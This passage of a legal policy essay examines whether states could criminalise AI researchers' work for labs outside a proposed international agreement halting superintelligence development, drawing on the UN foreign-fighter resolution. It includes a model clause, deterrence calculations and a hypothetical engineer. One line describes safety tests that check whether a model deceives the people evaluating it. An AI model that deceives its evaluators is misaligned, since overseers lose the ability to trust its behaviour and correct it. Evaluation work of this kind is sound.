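A public list of labs would be the clearest way to define the offence, because a researcher can check it before signing a contract. But a lab might evade the list by changing its name or moving its staff to a subsidiary. The executive council in the MIRI draft starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. If it controlled the list, either government could block the listing of a lab it favoured. The *Kadi* judgments on UN sanctions also suggest that a lab would need some way to challenge its listing.

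Only the lab knows for certain when it has crossed a threshold of computing power, though such a threshold looks more objective. Scher and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks. An engineer could join a lab well below the limit and be committing a crime by the end of the month without knowing it. A threshold would also miss a lab with few chips that was good at finding more efficient algorithms.

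If the threshold applied to past training, it would also cover too many companies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold would also have to specify the precision of the operations it counts. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues count them in 16-bit terms, so the same limit would allow different amounts of training.

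Defining the offence by type of research would target the danger most directly. However, an improvement in training methods is restricted only if it would "significantly" raise a model's abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed, and researchers could argue for years about those words. The head of the technical body MIRI proposes could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk. Governments could adjust to such a sudden change, but an individual researcher could not, although the rule against retroactive criminal laws would protect her from punishment for work she did before it.

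The definitions can be combined. Officials could use computing power and type of research to decide which labs to put on the list, and courts would only need to check whether a lab was on it.

### What the person must know

Under Resolution 2178, the offence depends on the traveller's purpose. Scher and colleagues define ASI as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Hardly anyone would take a job in order to build that, so nearly everyone would be acquitted under a test of purpose. The MIRI draft avoids this problem for states by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at ASI. It would be hard to use such a presumption against a defendant in a criminal court without weakening the presumption of innocence.

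Paragraph 6(b), on paying for a terrorist's journey, has a better test, because knowledge is enough to convict. A researcher could be guilty if she knew that the lab was on the list. Her government could make her knowledge easy to prove by telling her in writing when she took the job. If the lab used another name, a court could apply the standard in American export law and decide whether she had been aware of a high probability that it was the listed one.

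### A model clause

A clause built from these choices might read as follows:

> Each state shall make it a serious criminal offence for its nationals and permanent residents, wherever they are, and for anyone on its territory, to do technical work for a listed AI laboratory, or to advise or train its staff, in person or remotely, knowing that the laboratory is listed. The offence does not cover work under a permit from the state, publishing research, reporting dangers to a government, or work during the first 90 days after the laboratory is listed.

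The word "technical" excludes staff such as cooks and accountants. The 90 days are a guess at how long a person needs to resign and move. The permit is mainly meant for safety research. Australia already uses permits for former defence staff.

### An engineer who changes jobs

Suppose Portugal has joined the agreement, and Inês, a Portuguese engineer, accepts a job at a listed lab in a state that has not. In her first year she builds tests that show whether a model will deceive the people checking it or help its users make weapons. In her second year the lab starts using her tests to train its next model, rewarding the model when it does well, and Inês moves to the team improving this training method. In her third year she goes back to Lisbon and advises the team by video.

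| Version of the offence | Year 1: safety tests | Year 2: training methods | Year 3: advice from Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling abroad to do banned research | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Employment at a listed lab | Offence | Offence | Offence only if advising counts as employment |
| Banned research for any lab | Probably no offence | Offence | Offence if the advice concerns banned research |
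| Model clause | Lawful with a permit | Offence unless the permit covers the new work | Offence without a permit |

A travel offence modelled on paragraph 6(a) never applies to Inês. She left Portugal intending to do safety work and changed jobs after she arrived. Even a flight back from a Christmas visit in her second year would not count, because by then the outside state was her state of residence.

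If the law bans working for the lab, she is a criminal from her first day, when she was arguably making the lab safer. If the law bans only certain research, it matches the danger more closely, but Portugal would have to prove when her work changed, and the evidence would be in the files of a lab whose government wants it to succeed. The permit helps a little, because Portugal would have her own description of her job from the first year and would need to show only that she was doing something else. A job title on her public profile or her name on a paper might be enough.

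It is unclear whether governments should give permits for safety work at all. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Inês's tests also served both safety and commercial purposes. A strict government might refuse every permit on the ground that each good engineer who does safety work frees another to do something more dangerous.

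I think the argument on the other side is slightly stronger. Careful staff are most needed at a lab outside the agreement, because it has no inspectors and members would otherwise have few people inside who could warn them. The MIRI draft protects people who report activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction and forbids members to retaliate against them, including by prosecution. If Inês reported the lab in her second year, Portugal could not punish her for the report. It is less clear whether Portugal could still punish her for working there, but doing so would discourage other engineers from reporting.

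### Is the ban necessary and proportionate?

The model clause does not stop anyone from leaving the country, so it mostly avoids conflict with the right to leave. It restricts the right to work, however, and the Lithuanian case on former KGB officers showed that a ban on private employment can also violate the right to private life. A court would probably focus most on whether milder alternatives exist and how heavily the clause burdens the researcher.

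The strongest objection is that milder measures might be enough. The MIRI team itself writes that many of the problems that outside states pose "are moot if they simply don't have the chips". If export controls work, a lawyer for Inês could ask why Portugal also needs to threaten her with prison. The lawyer could add that a government should first try MIRI's idea of paying former AI developers to do safer work.

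MIRI would answer that better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that pace, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft requires no monitoring below that level. This is a good argument for barring people who invent such algorithms from outside labs, but a weak one for barring those who build websites or run data centres, so the clause should probably be narrower than "technical work" if the list of labs is long. The trend also comes from years when thousands of researchers had huge numbers of chips for their experiments. MIRI expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel the members' advantage.

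Whether the burden is fair depends largely on how long the ban lasts. A rule for former intelligence staff can end after 30 months because secrets go out of date. Under an AI agreement, knowledge might go out of date more slowly, because member states would have stopped the research that would replace it. The MIRI draft has no end date and suggests the halt could last for decades, which could be the rest of a 30-year-old researcher's career. Lithuania's ban on private jobs failed even though it lasted only ten years. A ban on AI work would be easier to defend if it included pay for people who lose their jobs and regular review of each lab's listing.

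Whether the restriction is proportionate depends mostly on the size of the danger. If there is a 10% chance that ASI would kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues report many experts believe, almost any restriction on a few thousand well-paid people looks proportionate. A judge who thought the danger remote would think the restriction destroyed an ordinary career over a theory. Judges usually defer to governments on such questions, so the outcome might depend on what the government believed and could document.

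### A lab with a government behind it

The greatest difference between Inês and a foreign terrorist fighter is how the government of the country they go to treats the organisation they join. The Council told states to stop their nationals from joining Islamic State because no government could order the group to close. An AI lab is a licensed business with a known address, and its host state could close it in a day.

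A decision under Chapter VII also binds the host state. If the Council adopted the model clause for every UN member, the host would have to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, including its own citizens, to do technical work for the lab, so obeying would mean shutting the lab down. The Council could instead order the host directly to close the lab or stop training above a certain limit. This would take one decision about one state, rather than new criminal laws in all 193 member states.

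The Council has given such orders before. In 2006 it ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme and Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Neither obeyed, so the bans on technical help that the Council adopted alongside those orders still mattered. A personnel ban on AI work would likewise matter only if a host state ignored an order to close its lab. The sanctions on North Korea are therefore a better model than Resolution 2178, where the Council had no such government to command.

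The Council could also choose a personnel ban as a compromise, because some members might be willing to deny a lab foreign staff but not to close it. It could keep the 2014 resolution's limit to foreigners, so that the host's own citizens could go on working, or it could use Article 48 of the Charter to require only some states to act, leaving out the host. Either would be easier for the host to accept, but a rule limited to foreigners would give the host a reason to naturalise the engineers it most wanted.

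Entry rules would also be awkward. An AI version of paragraph 8 of Resolution 2178 would require the host state to turn back engineers it had recruited and whose visas it had paid for. The state would breach the UN Charter each time it admitted one of them, and only its own border guards would see the breach.

A permanent member could veto all of these measures to protect a lab, so drafting cannot solve that problem.

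### The treaty route

States can agree to bind their own nationals without the Council. Portugal could already adopt the model clause under its nationality jurisdiction, and an AI agreement could require every member to do the same. Members could also promise to extradite offenders to each other. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and members would meet that requirement because they had all adopted the clause. If the United States, China and most of their trading partners joined, Inês could keep her job only by giving up travel to most of the places where she has friends or might want to work next.

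The treaty's members could not bind a host state that stayed outside it, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The host could go on issuing visas, refuse every extradition request and hire its own citizens. Portugal also could not stop a Brazilian from taking Inês's place if Brazil had not joined. A duty imposed by the Security Council would cover Brazil whether or not it had joined the treaty.

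The members also promise one another fairly little about enforcing the ban on outside states. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal outline that the institute published in May 2026, Article I requires them only to help with, or not impede, reasonable measures that other members take. Article XII allows members to use trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans against a state that is trying to build ASI, and as a last resort cyber attacks or military force. It lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come first. Members may impose most trade and visa restrictions without anyone's permission, but they cannot make force against an outsider lawful by agreeing to it among themselves, because the outsider keeps its rights under the UN Charter.

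The treaty route does have one legal advantage for the researcher. The ban would come from an ordinary treaty and an ordinary statute, so no court could say that Article 103 of the UN Charter had put it above her human rights. Portugal would have to justify the ban like any other restriction on those rights.

A treaty is easier to leave than a Council decision, however. A member of MIRI's agreement can withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that time it must give up its large clusters of chips and chip-making equipment, so that it cannot start building dangerous AI as soon as it leaves. The draft has no equivalent rule for a departing member's researchers, who could join any lab that would hire them once their government had repealed the offence.

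## Would the duty keep researchers out of labs outside the agreement?

The duty would probably keep some researchers out, but the record on foreign fighters gives little reason to expect much more. Travel to Syria and Iraq almost stopped in the years after Resolution 2178. The new criminal offence seems to explain only a small part of that fall, and the main causes would be hard to reproduce against a lab that its own government supports.

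### The fall in travel

The flow of foreign fighters grew at first. In March 2015, six months after the vote, the experts who monitor the UN's Al-Qaida sanctions reported that it was "higher than ever". Their report, the UN Security Council's *Analysis and recommendations with regard to the global threat from foreign terrorist fighters* (2015), found that the number of reported fighters worldwide had risen by 71% since the middle of 2014. Part of the increase came from better reporting by governments. Many parliaments had also not yet changed the law, so the figure shows only that the resolution had no quick effect.

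At the peak, about 2,000 people a month were arriving, according to American officials. In April 2016 an American general said that arrivals had dropped to 200 a month. Two days later a military spokesman put the figure at a quarter of the peak or less, roughly 500 or fewer, according to The Express Tribune's *US military softens claims on drop in Islamic State's foreign fighters* (2016). By September, American intelligence assessments were as low as 50 a month, according to Witte, Raghavan and McAuley's *Flow of foreign fighters plummets as Islamic State loses its edge* (2016). These estimates are rough, but they all show a decline. By early 2018 the monitors' report to the UN Security Council (2018) mentioned only individual cases.

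The fall varied between states. One European state told the monitors that departures had dropped from up to 100 a month in 2013 and 2014 to fewer than five a month in 2016. In other states the rate fell by 20 to 50% in 2016, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 11 January 2017 from the Chair of the Security Council Committee* (2017).

### What caused it

Peter Neumann, who ran a research centre on radicalisation at King's College London, told Witte and colleagues that the numbers fell "basically because Islamic State is a failing entity now". People had joined because it was winning. James Comey, then director of the FBI, gave the same explanation for the United States, where departures fell from between six and ten a month in early 2015 to about one a month by May 2016. New criminal law cannot explain the American fall, because prosecutors there were using an existing law.

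In *Measures against jihadist foreign fighters*, a comparison of seven Western countries, Wittendorp, de Bont and colleagues (2017) found that France and Germany had also relied mainly on existing counter-terrorism laws. They question what the newer laws added, and they found that some people had reached Syria from France and Germany after the authorities had revoked their passports.

The route became harder too. Turkey built walls and ditches along its border with Syria and in some places stationed tanks every 50 yards. It said it had added more than 40,000 names to its no-entry list in a year and a half, compared with fewer than 5,000 in 2014. In August 2016 Islamic State lost its last foothold on the border. Haner, Wichern and Fleenor (2018), in *The Turkish Foreign Fighters and the Dynamics behind Their Flow into Syria and Iraq*, analysed 89 interviews with Turkish nationals and found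 that the low risk of the journey was one of five factors in the decision to go, along with others such as peer pressure from religious networks and the chance of revenge. So border controls probably deterred some people as well as catching others, though the number deterred can't be determined from the interviews.

Policing changed later than the law did. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center explains in *Foreign Terrorist Fighters: A Threat in Stasis* (2025) that until late 2015 most countries let would-be fighters leave and hoped they would not come back. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which seven of the nine attackers had returned from the war, Western governments began to see departing fighters as a danger to their own countries. For more than a year after the Council's vote, a state could have had the travel offence on its books while its police did little to stop people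 travelling.

Resolution 2178 contributed most clearly to border controls. Foreign governments supplied the names on Turkey's list, and paragraph 8 obliged Turkey to act on them. But the list predated the resolution, and sharing names remained voluntary, so the resolution probably sped up cooperation that would have developed anyway. The travel offence probably had less effect. A good test would compare states that adopted the offence early with similar states that adopted it late, but no such study seems to have been published.

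The resolution remains in force, but people still travel to join groups that are doing well. Islamic State's branch in Somalia grew from 300 fighters in 2023 to 1,600 by early 2025, with recruits from countries including Ethiopia, Morocco and Tanzania.

Neither of the main causes has a close equivalent for an AI lab. A researcher with a work visa can fly straight to her new employer, so no transit state can stop her. Nobody is likely to bomb the lab's territory, except perhaps as the last resort that the MIRI draft allows. The closest equivalent to military defeat would be a shortage of advanced chips. A lab that fell far behind for lack of chips would be less attractive to ambitious engineers, as Islamic State was to recruits once it was losing.

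### Where the researchers are

The MIRI team's rough figure of 5,000 covers technical staff at the top AI companies. The number of people who could learn the work fairly quickly must be larger, perhaps in the tens of thousands.

The best-known data on where AI researchers come from is now several years old. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, while 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. A smaller share worked abroad than in 2019. The figures leave out lab staff who do not publish, and the country of a first degree is only a guide to nationality.

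If the United States and China both joined an AI agreement, their territory alone would cover about 70% of this group. If China stayed outside, Chinese researchers, the largest national group among leading researchers, could go home to work, and American law would no longer bind most of those who did. The duty's value therefore depends heavily on whether China joins.

Moving between labs is normal. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that about 80% of the people Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Most of those who left probably went to another company in the same country, but a lab abroad would still be recruiting from a workforce used to changing employers.

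### Easier to find, harder to bring home

Researchers are few and have public careers, so governments could watch them more easily than they could the volunteers of 2014. Researchers also usually need a visa and a contract to work abroad, and many own homes and have families in the country they would leave. MIRI would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from even visiting states outside the agreement.

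Stopping a researcher at the airport also carries less risk than stopping a fighter, who may attack at home instead. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, people who had tried and failed to reach a war zone carried out about a tenth of the attacks that Islamic State inspired after July 2014. Abdisatar Ahmed Hassan tried twice in December 2024 to fly from Minneapolis to Somalia. Police arrested him two months later, after he had posted videos of himself with a knife and an Islamic State flag. An engineer who cannot leave might sell what she knows, but she cannot train a frontier model at home.

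Remote work, however, is hard to detect. Police can easily arrest an engineer in her own country, but first they have to find out that her video calls are with a listed lab. She doesn't have to cross a border, and the lab can pay her through a company in a third state.

Dual nationals are another gap. UN Security Council monitors noted in 2017 that some fighters had left from the country of their second nationality, so the first country did not necessarily know who they were. The same could happen with a researcher who holds two passports. If the host state gave her its own nationality, the duty would be even harder to enforce against her.

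Her family and friends are also less likely to help the police. Parents had good reason to call the police about a son leaving for Syria, because he might be killed, but they may be proud of a daughter with an offer from a famous lab. The researcher herself may believe that advanced AI will cure diseases and that the agreement is a mistake. A criminal ban has less moral force when many respectable people think the conduct is harmless or good.

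Fear of arrest can also keep people abroad. One state told the monitors that many fighters still in the war zone would probably not try to come home because they expected to be arrested. A researcher who regretted her move would have the same reason to stay at the lab. An amnesty for people who resign and report what they know would reduce this problem. MIRI's draft already offers asylum to those who expose violations.

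### Is the salary worth the risk?

A simple calculation, in which all the numbers are guesses, can show which parts of the threat matter most. Suppose Inês, the Portuguese engineer from the last section, earns $400,000 a year at home and a listed lab offers her $1 million a year for three years. She would earn an extra $1.8 million by moving.

Suppose she would serve five years if convicted, losing $2 million in pay, and would give another $3 million to avoid prison. A conviction would then cost her $5 million.

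The expected cost is that loss times the chance of conviction. If there is an 80% chance that the government discovers her work, a 25% chance that it can then bring her to trial, and an 80% chance that the court then convicts her, the chance of conviction is 16% and the expected cost is $0.8 million. On these numbers, Inês takes the job.

| Case | Detection | Trial | Conviction | Combined chance | Expected cost | Gain from the job |
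|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inês moves abroad | 80% | 25% | 80% | 16% | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |
| She moves abroad, and most countries are members | 80% | 60% | 80% | 38% | $1.9 million | $1.8 million |
| She works for the lab from Lisbon | 20% | 90% | 80% | 14% | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| She moves abroad, after turning down a $600,000 job at home | 80% | 25% | 80% | 16% | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

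Bosnia could have convicted at most about one traveller in five in 2014, so a combined chance of 16% is not low by comparison. Perfect detection would raise Inês's expected cost only to $1 million, because the hard part is getting her into court. If so many countries joined the agreement that she could hardly take a holiday abroad without risking arrest, the chance of a trial might reach 60%, and the job would no longer be worth it. Working from Lisbon carries about the same risk as moving abroad, because Portugal can easily put her on trial but will probably never notice what she is doing.

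Doubling the sentence would probably deter people less than doubling the chance of conviction, though both would raise the expected penalty equally. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. The 20-year maximum terms in American and Australian law may therefore add little deterrence.

Inês could also avoid trial by never returning to Portugal or the other member states. If she values the freedom to visit them at $50,000 a year, she would lose the equivalent of $1.5 million over 30 years, slightly less than she gains from the job. At $100,000 a year she would lose $3 million, so she would turn the job down. Such a ban therefore works best on people with strong ties to home and would hardly deter a 25-year-old with few ties.

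Deterrence also fails for the people who matter most. Sam Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reason to exaggerate a competitor's behaviour, but even a tenth of that would be worth more to Inês than the $5 million a conviction costs her, so she would accept even if conviction were certain. Employers can be easier to deter, and they were largely responsible for pulling American staff out of Chinese chip factories in 2022. But a lab with a supportive government and no business in member states has little to fear from those states.

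### Paying people to stay

The agreement would make leaving more tempting by closing the best-paid jobs at home. If Inês's pay in Portugal fell from $400,000 to $250,000, the gain from moving would rise to $2.25 million. This is the best argument for the funded placements in safer research that MIRI proposes. Those placements would also force outside labs to offer more.

The last row of the table shows a placement paying $600,000 a year. The gain from leaving falls to $1.2 million, and a conviction would now cost her $6 million, since she has more pay to lose. A 20% chance of conviction would be enough to keep her at home, down from 36%. A government could raise the chance of conviction from 16% to 20% far more easily than to 36%.

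Placements for all 5,000 people at that salary would cost $3 billion a year. This is a lot for a research programme, though the United States and China could afford it. Much of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway, and governments could not tell in advance who they were. The salary would also do little to keep engineers who care more about working on the largest systems than about money.

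Members could also reduce what the lab can pay. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. A lab that could not sell to the United States, China or Europe would have much less revenue for salaries, unless its government made up the difference. Members could impose an import ban without finding the researchers, which they would have to do to prosecute them.

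### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure deserves some caution, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The increase still matters for a rule on who can join a lab, because a lab might not need to recruit many researchers if AI systems can do their work.

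Scher and colleagues see automated research as a danger to their whole plan. They want the agreement to stop progress before AI reaches that point, because it might then become far more capable than humans within months or a few years. They cite experts whose median forecasts for automated research range from 2028 to 2033. A personnel ban that took five years to negotiate could lose much of its purpose before it took effect.

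On one reading, staff matter less every year, because a lab that can run thousands of copies of a capable model can replace many of the engineers it fails to hire. Some capable models are already available for anyone to download, and no agreement can recall them.

On the other reading, the few people who remain each matter more. Someone still has to choose what to investigate, notice when the results are wrong and decide what to try next. If each researcher directs the work of a hundred AI agents, a researcher who leaves takes much more research capacity with her.

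Both readings make the ban harder to enforce. Suppose an outside lab needs 500 researchers from a pool of 5,000. A ban that holds back 95% of them lets 250 through, which leaves the lab short. If AI systems do enough of the work for the lab to manage with 100, the same ban fails, and members would have to hold back more than 98%. No measure against foreign fighters came close to that rate while Islamic State was strong. The ban would have no effect on a lab that needed no outside researchers.

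The second reading seems more accurate for now, since people still led about three-quarters of the work at Anthropic by the company's count. A personnel ban could therefore slow an outside lab for some years, mainly by keeping out experienced research leaders. That delay could be valuable, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

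Automated researchers also need chips to run on. MIRI argues that a state with few advanced chips could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost. As AI systems take over more of the research, chip controls would take over more of the role intended for a personnel ban. Security at the labs inside the agreement would matter more too, because an engineer who left with a copy of a strong research model could supply much of her new employer's research labor.
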